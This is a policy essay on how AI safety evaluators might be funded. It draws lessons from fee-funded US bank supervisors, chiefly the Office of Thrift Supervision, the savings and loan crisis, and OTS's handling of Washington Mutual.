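# How to pay AI safety evaluators: lessons from the Office of Thrift Supervision and other fee-funded regulators

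## Regulators and evaluators paid by those they examine

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI company's models, or checks its safety practices, from outside the company. The most readily available source of funding for this work is often the company under examination. Bank supervisors faced the same problem long ago. The federal agencies that supervise American banks receive no ordinary tax revenue, and much of their funding comes directly or indirectly from banks. One of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), took nearly all its income in fees from the savings institutions it oversaw, and Congress abolished it after several of the largest collapsed in 2008. Its record is an obvious place to look for the effects of such payment on an examiner.

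In 2019, the Federal Reserve spent $1.84 billion on supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) spent $965 million, according to *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins 2020), a report for the US Congress. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) budgeted $1.06 billion for supervision in 2020.

### Thrifts, charters and examinations

A thrift is a savings and loan association or a savings bank. It takes deposits, and the law requires it to hold mostly home mortgages and similar loans. *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006) traces the savings and loan association to groups of members who pooled their savings to lend one another money for houses. Savings banks began as places to encourage people to save, and over time the two became hard to tell apart. In September 2004 the thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision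 (OTS) still had 55 per cent of their assets in mortgages on one-to-four-family homes, according to the agency's *OMB FY 2005 Budget/Performance Plan Submission* (2005).

A charter is the licence under which a bank or thrift operates. Since 1863 the founders of an American commercial bank have been able to choose between a national charter, which the OCC issues, and a state one. Thrifts had a similar choice between OTS and the states. The charter determines who the main supervisor is. It once also determined capital requirements, lending limits and other rules, but Blair and Kushmeider describe how those differences shrank over the decades, leaving the cost of supervision among the few that remained. A bank that changes its charter therefore changes its main supervisor, and if the old supervisor is funded by fees, it loses the fees that bank paid.

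Federal supervisors must conduct a full examination on each bank's premises at least every twelve months, or every eighteen for smaller banks in good condition. Checking whether the bank meets the rules is fairly mechanical, but deciding whether its managers run it soundly takes judgment. Examiners grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and also give it a composite grade. As Perkins explains, a bad grade can raise the bank's insurance premium, bring the examiners back sooner and lead to a formal enforcement action. The grades are confidential, so outsiders have little chance of noticing that an examiner has been generous until the bank is in trouble.

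### Where bank supervisors get their money

The table below combines Perkins's account of the present federal agencies with Blair and Kushmeider's of OTS and the states.

| Supervisor | Main institutions it examines | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| OTS (1989–2011) | Federal thrifts, some state thrifts, and their holding companies | Assessments on those institutions |
| OCC | National banks and, since 2011, federal thrifts | Assessments on those institutions |
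| Federal Reserve | State banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System; bank holding companies | Its own earnings, chiefly interest on securities |
| FDIC | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Deposit insurance premiums |
| State agencies | Banks and thrifts with state charters | Mostly assessments and examination fees |

An assessment is a fee that rises with a bank's assets, though usually less than proportionally. Under the OCC's schedule of January 2004, a bank with $700 million in assets owed $33,295 plus about 0.0093 per cent of its assets above $200 million every six months, or roughly $159,000 a year. A bank five times that size owed about $569,000, or 3.6 times as much. State agencies charged far less. Blair and Kushmeider calculated that four of them would have charged the smaller bank between $35,000 (South Dakota) and $62,500 (North Carolina) in 2002. A likely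 reason is that the FDIC or the Federal Reserve shared the work of examining state banks without charging them.

The OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) both relied on assessments for most of their funding. Assessments supplied about 99 per cent of the OCC's funding in 2004, and the OCC gives the figure as about 94 per cent in its fiscal 2027 budget. The OTS reported $245.2 million in assessments for fiscal 2008, or 92 per cent of its $267.3 million revenue. The Comptroller sets the OCC's rates under a power that Congress granted, and banks do not negotiate them. The OCC withdraws the money from each bank's account at the end of March and September and charges interest on late payments (OCC 2025). A bank that objects to its assessment can complain, shrink or change its charter.

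Unlike OTS and the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve stand to lose little money when a bank moves to another supervisor. Banks also fund the FDIC, through premiums, but every insured bank pays these regardless of which agency examines it. The Federal Reserve earns most of its income on securities it buys for monetary policy, although it does charge holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets for their supervision.

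Congress deliberately chose not to fund bank supervisors with taxes through yearly appropriations, and Wall (2017), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, offers two reasons. Money for examiners competes with other spending this year, while the harm from having too few examiners appears years later, when banks fail. Members of Congress also tend to learn about an agency from people who complain about it. When examinations are secret, the complaints come from the banks, and nobody complains that an examiner was too lenient. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) mentions the opposing argument that an agency with less to fear from elected officials is less accountable to them, and that the firms it regulates may gain influence as a result.

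### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or evaluator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. This can happen in several ways, although people often use the term as if it meant bribery or something close to it. A remedy for one kind of capture can fail to prevent the others.

An agency funded by fees has a reason to keep the payers satisfied, especially when they can switch to another agency. Perkins notes that banks may look for the most lenient supervisor and that supervisors may have an incentive to be lenient.

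Abolishing fees would not stop the prospect of industry jobs from influencing examiners. An examiner who hopes to join a bank in five years may not want a reputation for being difficult. Politicians face the same temptation. ProMarket (2021) lists jobs after office, along with lobbying and campaign finance, among the ways an industry gets what it wants from them.

Between visits, supervisors also rely largely on information the banks send them. Every bank files a quarterly account of its income, assets and liabilities, and in 2020 the most detailed version of the form ran to 91 pages. Supervisors can ask for more, but an agency that needs a firm's help to understand the firm's business may hesitate to antagonise the people who provide that help. It may also fail to ask about things the firm has not thought to measure.

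Examiners who spend years working inside a bank can come to see risk as its managers do, even when no one offers or expects a favour. At the end of 2004, the OCC kept full-time, on-site teams at each of its 25 largest banks, and the largest team had about 50 people. An agency's official purpose can have the same effect. OTS's mission was to keep thrifts safe and also "to encourage a competitive industry". A shared outlook is the hardest kind of influence to prove, because an examiner who has absorbed the bank's view will write the same report as one who has honestly concluded that the bank is right.

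The last route is through politicians, and Wall gives a well-documented example. From 1992 to 2008 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American mortgage finance. Fees on the two companies funded the office, but it could spend only what Congress approved each year, and the companies lobbied Congress to keep its budget small. Armando Falcon, a former director, said that with a bank supervisor's funding he would have had 60 examiners; he had between 10 and 15. A 2004 proposal would have withheld part of the office's money until its director resigned. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually put more than $187 billion into them. The damage here came from Congress's power to limit the regulator's spending, which is a separate matter from where the regulator's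 money comes from.

Political pressure sometimes favours stricter regulation. Before the financial crisis, many members of Congress resisted Basel II, an international agreement that they feared would let large banks hold less capital. Small banks also objected because they could not afford the modelling needed to benefit from it. Wall argues that the resulting delay left American banks better capitalised than many foreign rivals when the crisis came. He thinks this happened because the banks disagreed among themselves, whereas Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted nearly the same things.

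### Stigler's theory

The economic theory of capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by George Stigler of the University of Chicago. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can compel people, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices. Thrifts were one of his examples. Their regulator did not let a new savings and loan attract deposits by paying more than the prevailing rate in its community, which benefited the firms already there.

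Stigler argues that voters tolerate measures that benefit an industry at their expense because each voter loses too little from any one measure to make it worth studying. The industry gains a great deal, so it organises and gives the political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and fund-raising work.

His main test concerned the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. A second test, on occupational licensing, gave results that he called not robust.

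Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" and that political scientists and historians had described capture since the 1950s. They also identify three weaknesses in the paper. A regulator serving the public might have set the same truck limits, because thinly populated states have long rail hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Within a few years of the paper, Congress was deregulating airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industries hold on to the rules that protect them. And Stigler hardly distinguished the legislators who write a law from the officials who apply it.

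That last gap matters for anyone who cites him against fee funding. The payments in his theory go to parties and politicians, and his evidence doesn't address whether collecting fees to cover examinations corrupts an agency's examiners. His advice is still relevant, though. He wrote that the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

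### Two thrift crises, two regulators

OTS often gets the blame for the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. It did not yet exist.

- **1932–1933:** Congress sets up the Federal Home Loan Bank System, with the Federal Home Loan Bank Board at its head, and gives it the power to charter and regulate federal savings and loans.
- **1980s:** Thrifts fail in large numbers under the Bank Board. Blair and Kushmeider count 721 savings and loan failures between 1984 and 1990, about a fifth of the industry.
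- **9 August 1989:** In response, Congress abolishes the Bank Board and creates OTS as a bureau of the Treasury.
- **2007–2008:** OTS fails in its turn, as several of its largest thrifts collapse. The assets of the thrifts under its supervision drop from $1.57 trillion to $1.18 trillion in the year to September 2008.
- **21 July 2010:** President Obama signs the Dodd-Frank Act, which provides for the end of OTS.
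- **21 July 2011:** OTS's powers pass to other agencies. The office itself closes ninety days later, in October.

The official notices collected in Justia's *Federal Reserve System September 9, 2011* (2011) give the closing dates for the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Federal Reserve took over supervising thrift holding companies, the OCC took over federal thrifts, and the FDIC took over state thrifts.

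The two agencies also differed in their funding. According to Blair and Kushmeider, the earlier system charged thrifts no supervisory fees because it could draw on the fund that insured their deposits. If so, anyone who cites the 1980s as a failure of fee-funded supervision is mistaken about both the agency and its funding.

### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator's task resembles a bank examiner's, but the evaluator has few of the examiner's powers. It gets access to a model, often before release, and tests, for example, whether the model can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. It may also try to bypass the model's safeguards, or compare the developer's safety promises with its conduct. Some evaluators place staff inside the company with access close to an employee's. Unlike a bank, a developer can usually turn its examiners away, because evaluators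 generally have no legal power to compel anything. An evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show it, for as long as the developer agrees, and the terms of access may also determine what it can publish. It cannot order changes to a model or delay a release. It also cannot require payment as the OCC does. Where the developer pays, the two must agree on a price, and the developer is generally free to hire someone else or nobody.

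## Supervision before OTS: the savings and loan crisis

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, OTS's predecessor, got almost all its income directly or indirectly from thrifts, but the White House and Congress controlled how much it could spend on examiners.

### How thrifts became insolvent

A typical thrift of the 1970s made fixed-rate mortgages that ran for decades and paid for them with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, it had to pay savers more while its old mortgages earned the same. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 1980s, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 per cent, which might now be worth $80,000 while the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000. The industry earned $0.8 billion in 1980 and lost $4.6 billion in 1981. By the end of 1982,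 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent.

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), an arm of the Bank Board, insured the deposits and had $6.3 billion in reserves. The National Commission on Financial Institution Reform, Recovery and Enforcement, which reported on the crisis in 1993, estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem, and many officials expected it to disappear once interest rates fell. The Bank Board therefore let the thrifts stay open.

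To make this possible, the Board cut the capital a thrift needed from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 3 per cent and relaxed the accounting rules. A healthy thrift that took over the mortgage in the example could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From 1982 it could write off the goodwill over up to 40 years, or $500 a year, while counting the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. The merger produced a paper profit of $1,500 a year for a decade. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital. The Board's enforcement powers depended on official capital, so these rules also made it harder for the Board to act against a thrift with no real capital.

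Meanwhile, Congress passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that let thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a building project, removed the ceilings on deposit interest, and raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Some states gave thrifts even more freedom. After many of California's largest thrifts switched to federal charters, the state allowed those that remained to invest in property without limit. The FDIC cites the view that states loosened their rules partly to keep the fees paid by state-chartered thrifts. California's supervisory department shrank from 178 staff in 1978 to 44 in 1983.

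An insolvent thrift had a strong incentive to gamble with these powers. Its owners had no capital left to lose, and they would keep the profits if a risky loan paid off. Insured depositors did not need to monitor how the thrift used their money, so it could grow quickly by offering a higher interest rate. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984.

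Problems with construction loans could go unnoticed for years. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and $40,000 in fees. The thrift would lend $1.28 million, pay itself the $280,000 from the loan, and report the fees as current income. The developer could hardly miss a payment before the two years were up, even if the project was failing. Property prices then fell, first in the Southwest, and many of these loans went bad.

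From 1986 to 1995, 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets failed. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, an FDIC study by Curry and Shibut, puts the total loss at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers bore $123.8 billion and the thrift industry $29.1 billion. Some published figures run as high as $500 billion, partly because some analysts added decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut compare this to saying that a $100,000 house cost more than $300,000 because the buyer paid that much over a 30-year mortgage.

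### Who set the Bank Board's budget

The Bank Board received $71.5 million in 1984, according to *Financial Audit* (1986) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Thrifts paid $17.2 million of this in examination fees and $11.5 million in assessments. Another $28.4 million came from FSLIC, which collected premiums from thrifts, and $11.9 million came from the twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which thrifts owned. The industry therefore funded the supervisor that failed in the 1980s, as it later funded OTS. Blair and Kushmeider's statement that the earlier system charged thrifts no supervisory fees is wrong for 1984.

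But the Board could not spend that money freely. Congress had to approve its budget, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) closely monitored its spending and staffing. OMB and the government's personnel office limited how many examiners the Board could hire and what it could pay them. In 1984 its examiners earned $24,775 on average, compared with $30,764 at the OCC, $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. Thrifts offered far more and regularly hired away the Board's experienced examiners. Until the end of 1984 the Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued only its strongest cases and compromised on many of those.

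The administration wanted a smaller government and pressed the bank supervisors to cut examiners, although taxpayers did not pay for them. The FDIC judges that the pressure affected the Bank Board most. The banking agencies also underestimated the need for examiners. The FDIC notes that they thought computers and off-site monitoring would let them examine less often.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) found that a shortage of supervisors can do measurable harm. It studied the Home Loan Bank responsible for Texas and four other states, which moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, mainly for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Two field supervisors remained for nearly 500 thrifts. At the end of the year OMB ordered staff cuts, which reportedly discouraged recruits, and the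 district needed an exemption to hire more examiners.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's federal thrifts with those elsewhere, which operated under the same rules. After the move, the district's thrifts increased their risky property investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets more than the others did. The extra risk-taking stopped after early 1986, when other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The district's thrifts also failed more often and at greater cost. Commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, which is evidence against falling oil prices as the explanation. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes part of the higher cost to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts. The study shows what happens when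 supervisors are missing. OMB caused only a small part of the shortage, because the staff who resigned worked for the Home Loan Bank, not the government.

### The examiners move to the Home Loan Banks

Until 1985 the Bank Board divided the work of overseeing thrifts between two groups. Examiners, who were federal employees, checked whether a thrift had followed the rules. Supervisors, who worked for the regional Home Loan Banks, decided what to do about the findings. The two groups distrusted each other. Examiners suspected the supervisors of being overpaid friends of the industry, and the examiners' reports sometimes took months to reach the supervisors.

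On 14 March 1985 the Board voted to transfer its examiners to the Home Loan Banks, and the change took effect on 6 July. The main purpose was to escape federal limits on examiners' pay and numbers. It worked, and the system grew from 1,063 examiners and supervisors in June 1985 to 2,068 in June 1988, according to GAO's *Thrift Failures* (1989). Bank Board officials told GAO that higher pay had also attracted more experienced people.

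The new examiners came too late to prevent most of the losses, because the worst loans were already on the books. The Board also often took no formal action when examiners found problems. GAO studied 26 thrifts whose failures accounted for more than half of FSLIC's estimated losses in the period it reviewed. Examiners had documented serious problems at these thrifts, in some cases for five years or more, but the Board had taken formal enforcement action against only nine. Supervisors had obtained written promises of improvement from 22 of the thrifts, and half of those broke them. GAO's *Troubled Thrifts* (1989) reported that the Board had taken no formal action against more than half of 424 thrifts it was watching closely. FSLIC also lacked the money to close insolvent thrifts, and the industry fought attempts to provide it in 1986 and 1987.

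### Lincoln Savings

From 1984 the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, tried to restrain fast-growing thrifts, but the industry, the administration and important members of Congress opposed his efforts. *The S&L Debacle*, a Heritage Foundation lecture, describes OMB's feuding with Gray as highly damaging but an honest mistake. It argues that campaign contributions increasingly shaped the government's decisions after 1985.

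The best-known example is Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California thrift that Charles Keating, an Arizona property developer, acquired in 1984 through his company American Continental. Under Keating, Lincoln moved out of home loans and into land, shares and high-risk bonds. In January 1985 the Bank Board barred insured thrifts from putting more than 10 per cent of their assets into such direct investments without permission. Lincoln challenged the Board's power to impose this rule on state thrifts and lost in court. The Home Loan Bank of San Francisco began examining Lincoln in 1986 and found that it had exceeded the limit by about $600 million.

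Keating had given or raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and political causes of five senators: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. In April 1987 four of them met Gray to discuss Lincoln, and a week later all five met the San Francisco regulators. The regulators told the senators that they were about to refer the case to the Justice Department for possible crimes. In May they recommended that the government seize Lincoln.

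Gray's term ended the next month. Under his successor, Danny Wall, the Board did not act on the recommendation. Instead, it took Lincoln away from the San Francisco examiners and started a new examination from Washington. The government seized the thrift in April 1989, when its assets had grown from $3.9 billion to about $5.5 billion. Lincoln's branches had been selling American Continental's uninsured bonds, and more than 20,000 people, many of them retired, lost money on them when the company went bankrupt. Lincoln's failure cost the government about $3.4 billion. Some of that loss already existed in 1987, so the delay did not cause all of it.

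The Senate's ethics committee reprimanded Cranston in 1991 and criticised the other four less severely. People still dispute whether the senators' meetings led to Wall's decision. Keating, when asked, said he certainly hoped his money had influenced the politicians.

By 1987 the San Francisco examiners who wanted to close Lincoln worked for a bank that thrifts owned. The officials who overruled them were presidential appointees at a federal agency. This one case shows that a public body can be the weaker part of a supervisory system when the firm under examination has powerful friends, but it doesn't show that industry-owned supervisors are generally stricter.

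### Was the industry too close?

Another explanation for the crisis is the Bank Board's ties to thrifts. The Board had to promote home lending as well as regulate the lenders. The Home Loan Banks had a greater conflict of interest, because they lent to the thrifts they supervised and thrift executives held most of their board seats. GAO called the conflict between promoting and regulating a basic structural flaw. The Board replied that Congress had given it both roles by law. The 1985 transfer made the flaw worse in one respect, because it made the Home Loan Banks responsible for examining thrifts as well as supervising them.

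Good evidence supports this view. In the early 1980s, when enforcement was weakest, supervisors at the Home Loan Banks already decided how to respond to examiners' findings, and OMB's pay limits did not apply to these supervisors. The industry had also helped write the law on enforcement, and one of its lobbyists later admitted that the industry had probably won too much protection. A bigger budget would not have removed these ties.

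The two explanations are compatible. Too few examiners meant that the Board often learned of problems late, and its closeness to the industry made it slow to act on the problems it did find. The record does count against the idea that government control of the budget is enough to protect a supervisor. In this case that control kept examiners scarce and badly paid, and escaping it allowed their number to almost double in three years. The extra staff came at a price, however, since the examiners now worked for organisations that thrifts owned. Anyone designing a similar arrangement therefore has to decide separately who pays for examiners, who can limit their number, and who employs them. (Legislative control of budgets at other regulators comes up again under the choice of funding source.)

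### The 1989 reform

The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) of August 1989 replaced the Bank Board with OTS, abolished FSLIC, made the FDIC the insurer of thrifts, and took supervision away from the Home Loan Banks. It also created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with failed thrifts, with an initial $50 billion. Congress had to add money three times, and the corporation eventually received $91.3 billion to cover losses.

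FIRREA also phased out the use of goodwill as capital, which pushed a number of weak thrifts into insolvency. Many owners sued, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts with thrifts that had taken over insolvent ones on the promise of favourable accounting.

In its first months, as GAO found in *Financial Audit* (1992), OTS collected more from thrifts than it needed to cover its costs.

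## How OTS earned its money and supervised its largest thrifts

OTS was still collecting more than it spent in the years before the 2008 crisis. It billed each thrift twice a year. According to the hearing papers in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the bill depended on the thrift's size, condition and complexity. The size charge rose more slowly than assets, as the OCC's did. The condition charge was a surcharge for poor examination grades, equal to 50 per cent of the size charge for a composite grade of 3 and 100 per cent for a 4 or 5. The complexity charge covered large operations that a thrift's own assets did not reflect, such as servicing loans for other lenders.

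A downgrade raised a thrift's fees, so the fee schedule itself gave OTS no reason to grade generously. OTS would lose money only if a thrift shrank, failed or moved to another supervisor.

The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2007* (2007) gives five years of figures. The surplus column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($m) | Operating expenses ($m) | Surplus ($m) | Staff at year end |
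|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 169.4 | 153.4 | 16.0 | 902 |
| 2004 | 181.7 | 178.7 | 3.0 | 882 |
| 2005 | 206.8 | 187.4 | 19.4 | 900 |
| 2006 | 236.5 | 199.4 | 37.1 | 968 |
| 2007 | 242.8 | 218.1 | 24.7 | 1,024 |

The surpluses add up to about $100 million, so OTS could have afforded more examiners. Instead, it had cut about a quarter of its workforce between 2001 and 2004, while the assets of the thrifts it supervised grew by half, the Washington Post reported in November 2008. OTS's own managers made these cuts, whereas in the 1980s the White House had kept the Bank Board short of examiners. John Reich, who became director in August 2005, resumed hiring. OTS added 72 examiners in fiscal 2007, but 48 were entry-level, and the mortgage market was already in trouble.

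### How much Washington Mutual paid

Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift with more than $300 billion in assets and 43,000 employees, was by far the largest institution OTS supervised. It provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's assessment revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). A Senate press release, *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, gives the same range as a share of OTS's budget from 2005 to 2008. The Regulatory Review's *Senate subcommittee staff report faults OTS in Washington Mutual collapse* reports that the thrift paid OTS at least $30 million a year.

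These figures are roughly consistent. A payment of $30 million would have been 14.5 per cent of OTS's total revenue in 2005, 12.4 per cent in 2007 and 11.2 per cent in 2008, so the common figure of "about 12 per cent" fits the last years before the collapse. The dollar figure can't be right for 2003, when it would have been nearly 18 per cent of revenue. The inspectors general also mistake OTS's total 2008 revenue for its income from assessments. Dividing by assessments alone raises that year's share by about one percentage point.

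Washington Mutual paid OTS far more in fees than its own examinations cost. OTS spent 31,521 hours on the examination that began in January 2007, or about a year's work for 15 full-time employees. At the agency's average cost of $213,000 per employee, that work cost a little over $3 million, about a tenth of the thrift's fees. The rest of the fees helped pay for headquarters and the supervision of other thrifts. If Washington Mutual had left OTS in 2007, the agency would have lost about $30 million in income and saved only a small part of that in costs. The net loss would have been enough to eliminate that year's surplus.

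### What the examiners found

In 2005 Washington Mutual moved from conventional mortgages towards riskier ones, partly to compete with Countrywide, another large mortgage lender. It expected to earn more than ten times as much from selling a subprime loan (one made to a borrower with a poor credit record) as from selling a government-backed loan. It also made many "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due each month and add the rest to their debt. Borrowers could state their income without proving it on 73 per cent of its option mortgages and half of its subprime loans.

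OTS examiners noticed the danger early. The table draws on findings from the inspectors general and exhibits from the Senate subcommittee. "Underwriting" means deciding whether a borrower is likely to repay.

| Report sent | Main findings on lending | Composite grade |
|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | Underwriting of home loans less than satisfactory; critical errors in up to 57 per cent of some samples checked by the thrift's own reviewers | 2 |
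| August 2005 | Underwriting still less than satisfactory; a strong market might be hiding the risk | 2 |
| August 2006 | Some improvement in ordinary home loans; too many serious errors at Long Beach Mortgage, the group's subprime lender | 2 |
| September 2007 | Subprime underwriting still less than satisfactory; 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers | 2 |
| September 2008 | Managers had failed to control lending risks that their own staff had pointed out for some time | 3 from February, 4 from 18 September |

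A grade of 2 means "fundamentally sound". Until 2008 OTS also gave Washington Mutual a 2 for the quality of its assets and a 2 for its management, although examiners criticised both every year. The good grades kept its deposit insurance cheap. The thrift paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006. Its premiums from then to June 2008 came to $215.7 million, but it paid only $51.3 million because Congress had given long-standing contributors to the insurance fund a credit.

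When the inspectors general asked why Washington Mutual's asset grade had stayed so high, OTS examiners replied that the thrift was making money and borrowers were paying. Under OTS's own handbook, however, profitable loans and an absence of recent losses were not enough if a thrift was taking large credit risks. In September 2005 the examiner in charge wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" while losses remained low. Washington Mutual made almost $618 billion of home loans from 2005 to 2007.

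Between 2003 and 2008, OTS examiners made 545 findings at Washington Mutual, of which 67 were "criticisms", the most serious kind. But OTS relied mainly on the thrift's own computer system to track whether it had fixed the problems. The inspectors general asked OTS about 39 criticisms that still appeared to be open. Sixteen dated from 2008 and remained unresolved. OTS produced some evidence that another 16 were closed, but for half of these the evidence was only handwritten notes on the thrift's reports. For the other seven, OTS had no evidence or said that a new finding on the same problem had replaced the old one.

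OTS also missed a chance to impose conditions in early 2006, when it relied on promises of better lending and let Washington Mutual bring Long Beach inside the thrift. That June, an OTS official wrote that the agency had given managers "the benefit of the doubt" and still had the same concerns six months later.

### Enforcement in the last year

OTS could have acted much earlier. Its policy called for formal action, which is public and enforceable in court, when a thrift failed to keep its promises to correct problems. In October 2007 it formally ordered Washington Mutual to fix its controls against money laundering, but it never issued a formal order about the thrift's lending. One examiner suggested a reason in June 2007, writing that Washington Mutual's managers were not interested in OTS's opinions and wanted "black and white, violations or not". A thrift making record loans can dispute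 an examiner's judgment more easily than a finding that it broke a rule.

OTS also softened rules that might have strengthened its examiners' position. In October 2006 the federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on unusual mortgages. Lenders were to check whether borrowers could afford the full payments, not just the low initial ones. Washington Mutual calculated that this would cut its loan volume by 33 per cent. According to the Senate subcommittee, OTS had used the thrift's data to argue for weaker standards while the regulators were drafting the guidance. OTS then treated the guidance as something thrifts "should" follow and gave them more than a year to comply, while other regulators expected banks to comply at once.

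Washington Mutual lost $1 billion in the last quarter of 2007. On 27 February 2008 OTS lowered Washington Mutual's composite grade to 3 and asked the thrift's board to pass a resolution promising improvements. A Washington Mutual employee drafted the resolution. It dealt with raising capital or selling the thrift and did not mention the lending problems that examiners had reported for years. Two OTS regional officials objected that it required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it and the board passed it in March.

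OTS's next step was a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to fix problems. It told the thrift's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, in June, and he pressed for a delay. The FDIC wanted the agreement to require $5 billion in new capital. OTS considered the FDIC's model faulty and thought a recent injection of $2 billion was enough, so the two agencies settled on a plan for raising capital if necessary. OTS also agreed to drop an outside review of the board at Washington Mutual's request, although its examiners had criticised the board for years. OTS signed the agreement on 7 September and closed the thrift 18 days later. The Senate subcommittee calls the memorandum a formal action, but the inspectors general class it as informal, and OTS's chief operating officer called it "a benign supervisory document".

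Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, argued that stronger action in 2006 or 2007 might have reduced the losses, but he conceded that it was speculative to say it would have saved the thrift (*Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, 2010).

### How OTS resisted the FDIC

The FDIC insured Washington Mutual's deposits and had one examiner assigned to the thrift full-time. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC needed permission from OTS, the thrift's main supervisor, to send more. To get it, the FDIC had to show that the thrift posed a high risk, but it needed access to the thrift's records to measure that risk.

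OTS used this agreement to limit what the FDIC could see:

- **2005:** OTS admits FDIC examiners but does not let them review Long Beach.
- **2006:** An OTS official writes in January that there is to be "absolutely no FDIC participation" in examinations of thrifts graded 1 or 2. In September OTS rejects an FDIC request concerning Washington Mutual. It relents in November after the dispute reaches both agencies' headquarters.
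- **2007:** OTS lets FDIC staff in but refuses them access to the home-loan files, which would have shown how carefully the thrift was lending.
- **2008:** OTS objects that nine FDIC examiners are too many and tells the FDIC not to take an active part in the examination.

By the summer of 2008 OTS and the FDIC were openly quarrelling. In July an OTS official complained that the FDIC was confusing its role as insurer with that of the main supervisor. The FDIC wanted the thrift's composite grade to be 4 and sent OTS its reasons on 11 August, but OTS did not agree until 18 September, a week before the thrift failed.

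The FDIC did not do especially well either. Its separate risk ratings, on a scale from A to E, fell from B in early 2004 to C in mid-2007 and E in mid-2008, so it recognised some of the danger. But the loans had not yet gone bad, so the FDIC, much like the OTS examiners, accepted OTS's composite grade of 2 throughout. It could also have asked its own board to approve enforcement action, but never did. A senior FDIC official told the Senate subcommittee that other agencies would have regarded doing so as "an act of war".

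The dispute did not directly involve supervisory fees, because the FDIC was not trying to replace OTS as Washington Mutual's main supervisor. OTS said that the FDIC could rely on its work and that two sets of examiners would burden the thrift. In effect, OTS kept out the one agency that would have had to pay if OTS was wrong.

### "My largest constituent"

The best-known document in the case is an email Reich sent in May 2007 about a lunch with Killinger, whom he called "my largest constituent assetwise". In American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*, Carl Levin, the senator who led the inquiry, responded that OTS was supposed to work for the public and that Washington Mutual was not its constituent. The email alone doesn't prove favouritism, because Reich may have used the word innocently. *Statement of John M. Reich* (Reich, 2010) lists nearly 12 years on a senator's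 staff, where "constituent" is an everyday word.

Other documents make the innocent reading harder to accept. In February 2008, with losses mounting, an OTS official expressed hope in writing that the agency would not place "unrealistic expectations or demands" on the thrift's managers. Two years earlier, an official had suggested OTS might have to "rely on our relationship" to restrain the growth of bad lending. A Washington Mutual employee reported in May 2006 that a colleague had persuaded OTS to "see the light" and reduce the severity of a finding. An FDIC email from April 2008 described OTS as "very aware of the political clout of WAMU within their agency".

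OTS also courted the industry openly. In its 2007 annual report, it promised supervision with "a minimum of burden" and printed praise from thrift executives, including one who urged the agency to promote the "very extensive benefits" of its charter. Staff took information booths to 31 events that year, including bankers' conventions, to explain the advantages of the thrift charter and of OTS supervision.

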